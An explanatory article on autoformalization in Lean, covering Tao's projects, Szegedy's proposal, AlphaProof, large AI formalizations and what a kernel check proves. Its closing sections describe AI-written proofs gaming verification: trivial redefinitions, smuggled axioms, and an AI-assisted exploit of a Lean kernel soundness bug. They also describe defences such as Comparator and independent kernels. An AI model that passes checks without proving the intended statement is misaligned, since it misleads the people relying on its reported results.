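# Autoformalization as a route to verifiable AI output

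## How proof assistants work, and how Terence Tao's projects use them

Autoformalization is the use of AI to turn ordinary mathematical writing into code whose proofs a computer can check. Mathematicians normally check each other's proofs by reading them, which works when proofs arrive slowly and readers know something about the author. AI systems now write proofs faster than people can read them, and a wrong AI proof can look much like a right one. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (2026), a set of lecture slides, describes this as a verification crisis and predicts that checking based on trust will not work once machines produce proofs at scale. If a proof is written as code, a program can check it step by step and reject it if any step fails, no matter who or what wrote it. Some researchers hope the same method will make other AI output checkable, starting with software.

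### Statements, proofs and the kernel

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and which checks that code step by step. Several exist, including Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light, but the most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Here is a complete Lean theorem, which says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

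```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It takes two natural numbers m and n, assumes that m is even (`hm`) and n is even (`hn`), and concludes that m + n is even. The rest is the proof. Its first line extracts from `hm` a number a with m = a + a, and the second extracts from `hn` a number b with n = b + b. The last line gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n, and uses `omega`, a small search program that comes with Lean, to do the arithmetic.

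The example uses `Even`, which is defined in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, whose contents human experts review. Mathlib defines a number n as even if n = r + r for some r. The library has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Anyone can cite a theorem from the library instead of proving it again.

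When Lean compiles the example, it expands the proof into an expression in Lean's underlying logic, with the shortcuts written out. In that logic, a type theory, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The kernel, a small part of Lean, works out the expression's type by fixed rules and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement. This check is mechanical even when finding the proof took great ingenuity.

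So the origin of a proof makes no difference to whether it is correct. `omega` might have a bug, and a language model might have guessed all three lines, but the kernel examines only the finished expression, and a bad guess ends in an error message. In *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), for instance, AI agents wrote all of the Lean code and Python scripts generated data for the proofs, which the kernel then re-checked. Readers of such a project don't have to trust the agents or the scripts. They do have to trust the kernel, and its small size makes it practical for people to inspect it. (Kernels can have errors, and a formal statement can fail to mean what its author intended.)

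Lean also has a keyword for a missing proof, `sorry`. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that a mathematician without a proof can write `sorry` and still rigorously derive whatever follows from the unproved statement. Large projects depend on this because it lets their leaders write down hundreds of statements first and have other people prove them in any order.

### The cost by hand

Formalization means writing a mathematical statement or proof in a proof assistant's language, and until recently people did nearly all of it by hand. The best-known example is Hales's theorem, the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres in three dimensions. The formal proof is about 500,000 lines long, and Hales reports that it took about 20 work-years.

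Terence Tao, a Fields medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, found out why formalizing a proof is so slow when he learned Lean in October 2023. *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, Kevin Hartnett's June 2026 profile in Quanta, reports that Tao wrote a ten-page proof about a known inequality and expected to formalize it in a week, but took nearly a month. The hard parts went smoothly, but the steps that a paper would leave out did not. To use the fact that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3, Tao had to find the right lemma (a small result used to prove a larger one) in Mathlib. He also had to specify, each time he wrote "3", whether he meant a natural number, an integer or a real number.

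The prospects looked worse for current research. In November 2023 the number theorist Kevin Buzzard argued on Mastodon (xenaproject, 2023) that even stating the main theorems of some recent number theory papers would be an extremely long project, and he called proving Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean "a gigantic project". Hales notes that on September 4, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that AI had proved the theorem in Lean in 11 days.

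### Two projects with many contributors

Tao had wanted large collaborations in mathematics for years. In 2009 he joined the Polymath Project, in which Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help solve a problem in the comments of a blog. The project produced new theorems, but as Hartnett explains, each additional participant could introduce mistakes, and a moderator had to check everything by hand. Lean removed most of the need for this manual checking.

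Tao's first project of this kind began on November 13, 2023, four days after he, Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners had posted a proof of Marton's conjecture, also known as the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa (PFR) conjecture. It concerns sumsets, which are formed by adding up every pair of numbers in a set. Ten random numbers give about 50 different sums, but the numbers from 1 to 10 give only 17, because many of the sums coincide. Marton's conjecture makes precise the idea that a set with few sums must have a lot of structure. The four proved the version in which the set, A, consists of strings of bits, added without carrying. If the sumset is at most K times as large as A, then at most 2K¹² shifted copies of a single subgroup no larger than A cover all of A.

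Within a day Yaël Dillies, a doctoral student, had set up a 13-section blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical language that lists the definitions and lemmas a formalization needs. Tao split the argument into lemmas with proofs of about five lines, where a typical paper might have 20, and on November 22 he posted 22 open lemmas for volunteers to claim. One later task took Kim Morrison 46 minutes. The project took about three weeks and produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem, along with basic material on Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, that Mathlib had lacked.

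Suppose a stranger volunteers to prove one of the 22 lemmas. Its formal statement is already in the project's files, with `sorry` where the proof should be, and the stranger sends in code to replace the `sorry`. If the code compiles, the lemma holds and other proofs can rely on it. A failed attempt does the project no harm. Other contributors need to agree on what the lemma says, but they don't need to read the proof or know anything about the stranger. Tao remarked that this division of labor let people prove a lemma without fully understanding the overall argument, and let people who understood the argument work on the blueprint without knowing the mechanics of Lean.

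Tao wrote little of the Lean code himself, and he concluded that mathematicians could lead such projects without much skill in Lean, provided they could at least state lemmas in it. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib initiative, doubted that this applied generally. He pointed out that volunteers had come because the project was famous and that young mathematicians get little credit for such work when they apply for jobs, so ordinary theorems would not attract many people.

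The second project needed far more labor. Tao announced the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to find out which algebraic laws imply which others. The laws concern a set with a single operation, which mathematicians call a magma. Examples are the commutative law, x + y = y + x, and the associative law, (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second, so a single counterexample is enough to disprove an implication. For example, the distance between two numbers is a commutative operation but not an associative one, because combining 1, 2 and 3 gives 2 or 0 depending on where the brackets go. Tao limited the project to laws that use the operation at most four times, which gives 4,694 laws and about 22 million possible implications.

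Contributors began with simple Python scripts that tested millions of small magmas, and within days they had settled more than 99% of the cases. They then ran automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs without human help, and worked out some of the hardest cases themselves. After a month 238 cases were left, and by the end of March 2025 only four remained. The project settled those too, according to *AI and Math State of the Art* (2026), an anonymous briefing. Lean checked the 22 million arguments from scripts, provers and volunteers, which were too many for referees to read.

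The mathematician John Baez said the project seemed "like a colossal waste of time" to him, and Buzzard found the mathematics dull. But it produced a new construction, "magma cohomology", which Baez, an expert on cohomology, said he had never seen before. Tao saw the project mainly as a pilot for a new way of working, in which people and machines divide up thousands of small problems and software checks the results.

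### IEANTN, and the bottleneck in reading

Tao's third project, the Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory Network (IEANTN), started in 2025 and uses AI as heavily as possible. Analytic number theorists estimate quantities such as θ(x), the sum of the logarithms of all primes up to x, which is close to x. Many theorems show only that the error is small once x is "sufficiently large", while explicit theorems give numbers for both. One that Tao cites shows that the error is at most 5.9651 × 10⁻⁷ times x whenever x is at least e³⁰.

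Such results depend on one another. Bounds on the Riemann zeta function give bounds on sums over primes, which give further results, so one arithmetic error can introduce errors into every later paper that relies on it. *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (Tao, 2026) describes the goal as a "living spreadsheet" in Lean. When someone improved a constant, AI tools would update everything that depends on it in hours or days instead of years. The work has already exposed errors in the literature, most of them minor. Many published tables were wrong in the last digit because they were computed with rounded arithmetic.

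The project at first ran much as PFR had. In January, Tao was handing out numbered lemmas to volunteers in *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2* (Tao, 2026). But on June 21, 2026, he reported that for several weeks AI had been finishing almost every formalization task he set within hours, according to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, an essay that summarizes his post on the social network Mathstodon. Only weeks earlier, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks to claim and complete the same kind of task. The AI proofs, however, ran hundreds of lines longer than human ones, repeated themselves and often worked at the wrong level of generality, so reading and organizing them had become the bottleneck.

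This is one project leader's impression, not a measurement, and the conditions favored the tools because the tasks were small and someone had already proved most of the results on paper. The volunteers were sometimes fast too. In January Tao had thanked them for nearly finishing one subproject in little more than a day. Math Inc., a company that builds autoformalization tools, also sponsors the project. Still, the speed is easy to believe given the large AI formalizations later in 2026. The complaint about quality is more informative than the claim about speed, since it comes from someone who wants the tools to succeed.

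In May, Tao sorted formal proofs by quality. Mathlib is at the top, with proofs that people have curated for reuse. IEANTN aims for what he calls prototype level, which is loosely organized but good enough for parts to move up later. The "bare proof" is at the bottom, because it establishes that a theorem is true but is hard to build on.

In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), Vasily Ilin and Brian Nugent document in detail what an AI proof looks like to an expert reader. They chose Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a textbook result in algebraic geometry which states, roughly, that certain algebraic invariants of a space are all zero above the space's dimension. They wrote the formal statement by hand, using only definitions already in Mathlib so that the AI could not make the theorem trivial by redefining its terms. Then they gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the textbook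 proof to follow. In nine working days it produced about 5,000 lines that compiled with no `sorry` left.

One of the two, an expert on Lean and Mathlib, spent a week reviewing the code. The overall argument was right, but the individual results and definitions had problems. In several places the agent had set out to prove that x = y, but the rest of the proof needed only "if x = 0 then y = 0", so it proved that instead. This was enough for the main theorem, but anyone who later needs x = y has to start again. The agent also introduced 62 definitions, and the reviewer judged only one of them well made. Another just renamed the condition that n is less than the dimension of the space. Needless names are harmful in Lean because many of its automatic tools rely on the written form of a statement and fail when a new name hides it.

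The AI then spent about two weeks making the specific changes the reviewer requested, even the large ones. But it found almost nothing else to generalize on its own, and its definitions did not improve. Ilin and Nugent's explanation is that the successful fixes had a clear test for being finished. A good definition has no such test, because its value depends on how useful it is in proofs that nobody has written yet. That explanation seems right to me, though the evidence comes from one theorem, one reviewer and the AI models of spring 2026.

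How much untidy code matters depends on who will use it. Ilin and Nugent accept that an AI agent could find useful facts in a large, untidy store of generated results, but they do not accept that such code belongs in a library for people. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. They support formalizing mathematics on a large scale, but expect that a rushed effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

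### What authors should have to show

In a 2026 post, Tao extended the point from Lean code to mathematics as a whole, describing a growing mismatch between how fast people and machines can generate proofs, verify them and digest them. His example was a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems, where nearly twenty claimed solutions were awaiting assessment, up from one or two at a time before the recent surge.

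In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) asks what mathematicians want when they say they want problems solved. Solving as many as possible is an inadequate goal because it rewards wrong solutions. Requiring the solutions to be verified fixes this, and autoformalization helps with verification, but a proof can be correct without anyone understanding it. Tao therefore adds that authors must explain the proof clearly, other mathematicians must absorb and accept it, and the result must eventually become part of the field's standard theory. AI speeds up the early stages most, so proofs will accumulate faster than mathematicians can read them.

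He thinks better AI writing would not fully solve this. When a human author struggles with a step, the text usually shows it through an especially careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers know where to slow down. A polished AI text can make routine and difficult steps look equally easy.

Tao endorses several recommendations for authors from the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement on AI and mathematics. Authors should disclose the tools they used, credit the sources of their ideas, and supply formal proofs where feasible. Credit and responsibility should stay with people. Tao adds a stricter test of his own, that authors should be able to give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on their result, with proper attribution. If they can't show that they are able to, he thinks nobody should publish the result. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if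 Lean has verified it.

This is a standard for publication, and a proof can fail it and still be correct. Other proofs can cite a theorem once the kernel has accepted it, even if nobody can lecture on it, so an unexplained proof still has some use. But other mathematicians can't learn the method from it, and the method is often what they wanted from a hard problem. That loss is small in IEANTN. IPAM's *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network*, the official project page, justifies the heavy use of AI by saying that these tedious estimates give human mathematicians little insight or technique. The standard matters most for AI proofs of open problems, which have no human-written argument to fall back on.

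## Training AI against a proof checker: Szegedy's proposal, AlphaProof and later systems

A system that learns by trial and error needs feedback on which of its attempts succeeded. In most subjects a person has to judge them, but in formal mathematics a proof assistant can check them automatically, as often as needed. Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, proposed using this feedback to build a general reasoning system in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

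### Why Szegedy wanted to start from ordinary text

In Szegedy's view, mathematical reasoning is just reasoning about anything people can specify precisely, such as a physical model or a computer program. A system that could learn any area of mathematics could therefore probably learn any science, as far as people can formalize it.

DeepMind's AlphaZero was the obvious model. It learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without studying human games, but self-play doesn't carry over to mathematics. A game has one starting position and an opponent that improves with the program, while a theorem prover needs a source of statements to prove. A program could invent its own, but Szegedy knew of no way to steer such a search toward useful theorems.

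Szegedy saw three problems with a system that worked only in formal language. It would lack data, because people had formalized only a tiny part of mathematics. It would also be hard to talk to. If left to explore alone, it would develop its own definitions and produce mathematics that looked alien to people. And people would have to formalize each new field by hand before they could apply the system to it.

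A system that can read papers and textbooks avoids all of this, but it has to learn translation as well as reasoning. Szegedy thought that learning both together would be easier than learning either alone. Written proofs leave out steps, and a better reasoner can fill larger gaps, so it can translate more loosely written text. Better translation supplies more formal statements for the reasoner to practice on.

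### The proposed loop

The simplest design has a translator and a prover. The translator writes several candidate formal statements for each informal one, the prover tries to prove or refute them, and the system keeps those that are true but not trivial as new training examples for the translator. Szegedy listed four ways in which this could fail:

- The initial translator is too weak to start the cycle of improvement.
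- The system accepts mistranslations as training examples, so the translator gets steadily worse.
- The translator produces many incorrect statements that the prover can never verify, and improvement stops.
- The system formalizes much of one field but never manages to move on to others.

He also considered direct translation too brittle and "unlikely to work in practice". A paper may rely on definitions in a textbook, use one symbol in two senses, or contain errors that a human reader would silently correct.

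His alternative was to translate only approximately. A neural network can represent a statement as an embedding, a list of n numbers that works like coordinates, and can learn to put statements with similar meanings close together. One network, e, would do this for formal statements. Another, a, would look at an image of a page and predict where the embedding of its correct translation should lie. (Szegedy preferred images to text because they keep the formulas and diagrams.) A third network would start from theorems already proved and choose inference steps that lead toward these predicted points. Its reward for reaching a true statement s would be based on the distance to the nearest target:

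reward(s) = −min ‖e(s) − a(p)‖, taken over all pages p

Suppose a page states that the sum of two even numbers is even. Network a turns the page into a point. The system derives many small facts from the definition of "even", and one of them is close to that point. If the fact is not trivial, the system treats it as the translation of the page and retrains network a on the pair. The other two networks learn from the same exploration, and the cycle repeats.

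Every statement the system finds this way already has a proof, so a poor prediction of the target only sends the search to the wrong place. The system can also learn from a failed search by treating the statement it reached as the goal. But nothing in the loop confirms that a true statement near the target has the same meaning as the original text. Szegedy acknowledged that checking translations automatically was still a "fuzzy, practical question". He suggested warning signs, such as a statement that is suspiciously easy to prove or unusually long.

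Two years later, direct translation worked better than Szegedy had expected. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), including Szegedy, gave OpenAI's Codex a few examples and asked it to translate competition problems into Isabelle's language. Codex had no special training for this, but it translated 38 of 150 problems (25.3%) perfectly. Its most common error was failing to match an informal concept to its formal definition. When a problem mentioned a "linear function", for instance, Codex used the name `linear` as if Isabelle already had the right definition under that name.

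Wu and colleagues then had Codex translate 3,908 problems and used the 3,363 that came out as valid Isabelle to train a separate prover. The prover found proofs for 782 of them, was trained on those proofs, and proved 1,011 in the next round. Its success rate on miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems formalized by people, rose from 29.9% to 35.2%. The experiment covered only half of Szegedy's loop, since the translator never improved. Training helped even though, at Codex's error rate, most of the practice problems must have been mistranslated.

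### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof applied the idea at a far larger scale, with Lean as the proof assistant. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof treats a proof as a one-player game. The position is the list of assumptions and goals that Lean currently displays. A move is a tactic, a short command like `omega` that changes the goals. Each move subtracts one point from the score, which rewards short proofs. A neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests moves and estimates how many more the proof will need, and a search explores the most promising sequences of moves. If a move splits the goal into several parts, the search has to prove them all, and it works on the hardest first.

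The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. To give it problems to practice on, DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model as a translator, using about 2,500 problems that experts had formalized by hand. The team improved the translator by having it retranslate problems that experts had already formalized. AlphaProof then tried to prove that the new and expert versions were equivalent, and the translations it proved equivalent became new training examples. Better reasoning thus improved translation, as Szegedy had hoped.

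The translator turned about 1 million informal problems into about 80 million formal ones, partly by producing several versions of each. Translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (days of work by one of Google's AI chips), compared with about 80,000 for the main training that followed.

During that training the system repeatedly picked a problem and chose at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it. Lean checked the result. The network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs. The system prioritized problems that AlphaProof solved only some of the time over those it always or never solved, and dropped any that it had disproved.

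For very hard problems, DeepMind added training at test time. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and AlphaProof trains on them before and while attempting the original. AlphaProof solved 43.7% of 258 past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem, and 58.3% with 500 TPU-days of this extra training per problem.

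DeepMind tried AlphaProof on the 2024 Olympiad as soon as the problems came out. Human experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. DeepMind had consulted the judges, who cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems, not translate them. One combinatorics problem was so awkward to state in Lean that the experts did not finish translating it on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator translated three of the five correctly.

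Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to refute the wrong ones. It eliminated 99% of them on one problem but only 7% on the hardest. It then proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Each took two to three days of training at test time, while contestants have hours. It solved neither combinatorics problem. A separate DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

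### What a mistranslated problem is good for

Just before the Olympiad, the translator got 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems right, but only a third of the combinatorics problems in the sample. So a large share of the 80 million training problems presumably did not match their originals. Hubert and colleagues argue that this mattered little, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove any valid formal statement.

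Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translator leaves out "greater than 2", the statement is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. If it writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes", the statement is true and easy to prove, because any even number n greater than 2 is 1 + (n − 1). AlphaProof can disprove the first statement and prove the second, and Lean will correctly accept both proofs. Both are legitimate exercises, but neither result has any bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

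AlphaProof's design also avoids a problem Szegedy feared, that a translator would get steadily worse by learning from its own mistakes. The prover trained on all the translations, correct or not, but new examples were used to train the translator only if they were provably equivalent to an expert's version.

The lecture notes *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* are more pessimistic. They describe valid but unfaithful statements as the core failure of training at this scale, and cite AlphaProof and Goedel-Prover, for which developers machine-translated 1.64 million problems. That seems too strong for training. Bad translations waste computing time, and a model would learn little from mostly trivial statements, but AlphaProof improved steadily on test problems that people had formalized. The warning does apply to tests. DeepMind had to correct miniF2F because some of its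 statements were false and others had contradictory assumptions, which make any conclusion provable. The warning also applies fully when someone wants the answer to a particular question, which is why DeepMind had people translate the Olympiad problems.

### From competitions to open problems

In January 2026, Aristotle, a Lean system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof of Erdős Problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem that an AI system was recognized as solving autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. The proof existed only as Lean code, so the write-up had to translate it into ordinary mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) classes the problem as minor and says it was solved with known methods. Another Erdős problem from the same period, Problem 397, turned out to have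 appeared in a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

DeepMind ran a more systematic trial with AlphaProof Nexus, which it described in May in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). The system solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, including two that had been open for 56 years. It cost a few hundred dollars per solved problem, not counting what DeepMind spent on the other 344. The system also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on sequences of whole numbers. The Erdős statements came from Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection, but AI had translated the OEIS conjectures into formal statements, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Aarhus University says its mathematician Gergely Bérczi also took part in the research, identifying suitable problems and validating the solutions.

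AlphaProof played only a supporting role. Nexus keeps a pool of proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but still contain `sorry` (*OEIS Open*, 2026). Copies of Gemini pick sketches from the pool, revise them using Lean's error messages, and can send individual gaps to AlphaProof. The search ends when a sketch has no `sorry` left and passes validation.

Within three months, a much simpler setup had done better on the OEIS conjectures. In August, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) reported that the best general-purpose model had settled 147 of the same 492. It ran in a plain loop with a command line, a text editor and Lean, but no specialized prover, and spending was capped at $50 per conjecture. The comparison is imperfect because the model was newer, but it suggests that progress in general language models mattered more than the elaborate search around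 them. As before, settling a formal statement answers the original question only if the translation is right.

### Formalizing whole proofs

Formalizing a known proof differs from finding a new one because the argument already exists and the difficulty is in the amount of detail. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalizes research papers. It takes the paper's source text and a separate file with the statements to be proved, builds a blueprint of lemmas much like those in Tao's projects, and works until every lemma has a proof. On two papers about Erdős problems it proved 258 lemmas and theorems. Aristotle failed on both after tens of hours. AI had helped discover the proofs in both papers. Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini, had found one of them on its own in ordinary language, and the system in *LeanMarathon* then turned it into a proof Lean could check.

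Companies have since done the same with much larger proofs. Math Inc. formalized the proofs of the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions, which are related to Hales's three-dimensional theorem. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and is about 13 million lines long, 26 times the length of Hales's proof. Dozens of AI agents wrote it under a single researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In October, Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by company staff, took 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

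Line counts exaggerate the achievement, since AI proofs tend to be long and repetitive. The elapsed times are stronger evidence, even though dozens of agents working in parallel do far more than 11 or 24 days of work. This speed is not limited to companies working on famous results, as the mathematician Scott Armstrong has described formalizing research papers in a day or two.

### How the forecast held up

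Szegedy forecast in the published paper that autoformalization could enable a "human level mathematical reasoning engine in the next decade". His earlier draft, Szegedy (2019), also titled *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, made the bolder prediction that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within that time. The published version is vague about its target. In his newsletter post *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, the mathematician Michael Harris asked which humans Szegedy had in mind. AI systems matched strong Olympiad contestants in 2025, and in 2026 they were settling questions that professional mathematicians had left open, years before Szegedy's decade was up.

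He was less right about the method. The successful systems translate directly, which he had thought unlikely to work, without needing his scheme of embeddings and guided exploration. Large language models, trained on huge amounts of text, can handle much of the ambiguity that worried him. For the proof assistant, the 2019 draft favored HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle, partly because Lean did not yet have a large library. By 2020 he considered Lean suitable too, and most AI developers settled on it as its library, Mathlib, grew.

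It is harder to tell whether autoformalization produced the reasoning ability. In July 2025 an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI solved five of the six Olympiad problems within the contest's time limits, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and former medalists graded them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, with official certification. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed expert translations and days of computation per problem, and had fallen short of gold.

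Szegedy was right that most mathematical knowledge is in ordinary text and that a strong system would have to learn from it. But he assumed that the system would have to turn the text into formal statements before it could learn to reason well. The 2025 results are strong evidence against that, because they show that a system can reach this level without producing formal proofs. They don't rule out that formal training is useful, since a model could learn from Lean proofs and then write in English. Autoformalization has mattered more for another use that Szegedy predicted, checking existing and new papers, and the need for it grows as language models write more proofs in ordinary language.

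## What a Lean check establishes and what people must still check

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by its models, many of them with Lean code attached. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard argued that Lean code does not guarantee that a paper is correct. He also argued against dismissing the code just because AI systems sometimes cheat and Lean's kernel had turned out to have a bug that summer. He proposed four questions to ask about any Lean code, particularly if AI wrote it: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether it exploits a kernel bug. Software can largely answer the last three, but people have to answer the first by reading the statements.

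### Whether the statement is the right one

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard gives this attempt to state it in Lean:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The error is easy to miss, and Lean accepts the statement as well-formed. Adding the assumption that a, b and c are positive fixes it.

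Nobody could prove the false version, so anyone who used it in a project would get stuck and find the mistake. Errors that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous, because the kernel would rightly accept a short proof, as with the version of Goldbach's conjecture that had "odd numbers" in place of "primes". The file would then contain a theorem named after Fermat that has almost nothing to do with his problem. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement someone intended.

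Checking one line is still far easier than checking hundreds of pages of argument. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on how people can supervise AI, gives this as its main argument for formal proof, but concedes that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. The advantage is smaller when the statement relies on definitions that Mathlib lacks. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new code, even without a proof.

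Axiom Math's classification of finite simple groups has the same problem. Buzzard found that the file with the final statement depends on over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines are definitions that determine what the theorem means, including definitions of most of the sporadic groups, which fit none of the infinite families. In November he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

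A successful proof can rule out some faulty definitions. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a faulty definition replaced one of the sporadic groups with some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and therefore unprovable. But a definition that is too loose would only make the list longer. The theorem would still be true and would be easier to prove, so a successful proof doesn't rule out this kind of error, and someone still has to read the 5,600 lines.

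Buzzard counted 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard had the impression that it published before some of the formalizations were finished. So a reader who knows only that a paper has Lean code can't tell whether the code covers the result in the title.

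### Compiling, axioms and comparison

Compiling is simple in principle, but large AI proofs take a lot of computing power and memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he tried to compile it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where unknown code can't damage other files, and soon ran out of memory. He told the company he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

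Code that compiles can still "prove" a theorem by assuming it. Lean lets anyone declare an axiom, a statement to accept without proof, so an author could declare Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then derive it in one line. The command `#print axioms` exposes this by listing every axiom a theorem relies on. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
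- `Quot.sound` lets people merge objects that count as the same, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become one fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one.

Anything else on the list needs an explanation.

A file can also mislead readers about which statement it proves. AI-written code might define a term called `RiemannHypothesis` with a trivial meaning, then prove that. Lean's developers provide a tool called Comparator to prevent this. Someone first writes a short "challenge" file that contains the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and uses only trusted definitions. Comparator then checks that the AI's code proves exactly this statement. The user also lists the permitted axioms and can add a second kernel, according to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index.

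The Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator for any proof that might be malicious, and it puts all unreviewed AI proofs in that category. This is reasonable because a system trained to get proofs past a checker could learn to pass it without proving anything. Comparator can't check whether the challenge file is right, so people must still read that file and the definitions behind it, but they don't have to read the rest of the project.

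### The soundness bug of July 2026

None of these checks helps if the kernel accepts a false proof. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has found an exception. Kumar's file compiled and contained no `sorry`, but it relied on a soundness bug, an error that lets a checker accept a proof of something false.

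Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same method would have "proved" any theorem. Lean's developers had a fix one hour after Gopinathan reported it, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean catches the error, but a program that passed its definitions straight to the kernel could. According to the release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), the bug worked even against Comparator.

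The usual protection against such a bug is to recheck the proof with a second, independently written kernel. Kumar's file also passed a check by nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did not have Lean's bug, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed, and his proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

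De Moura concluded that the error was in the program and not in Lean's logic. He also thought the episode supported using independent kernels, provided people keep both up to date, because defeating them had taken two separate bugs. Some users suggested restricting the features that had given Kumar direct access to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could get around the restriction, and the kernel has to reject bad input by itself.

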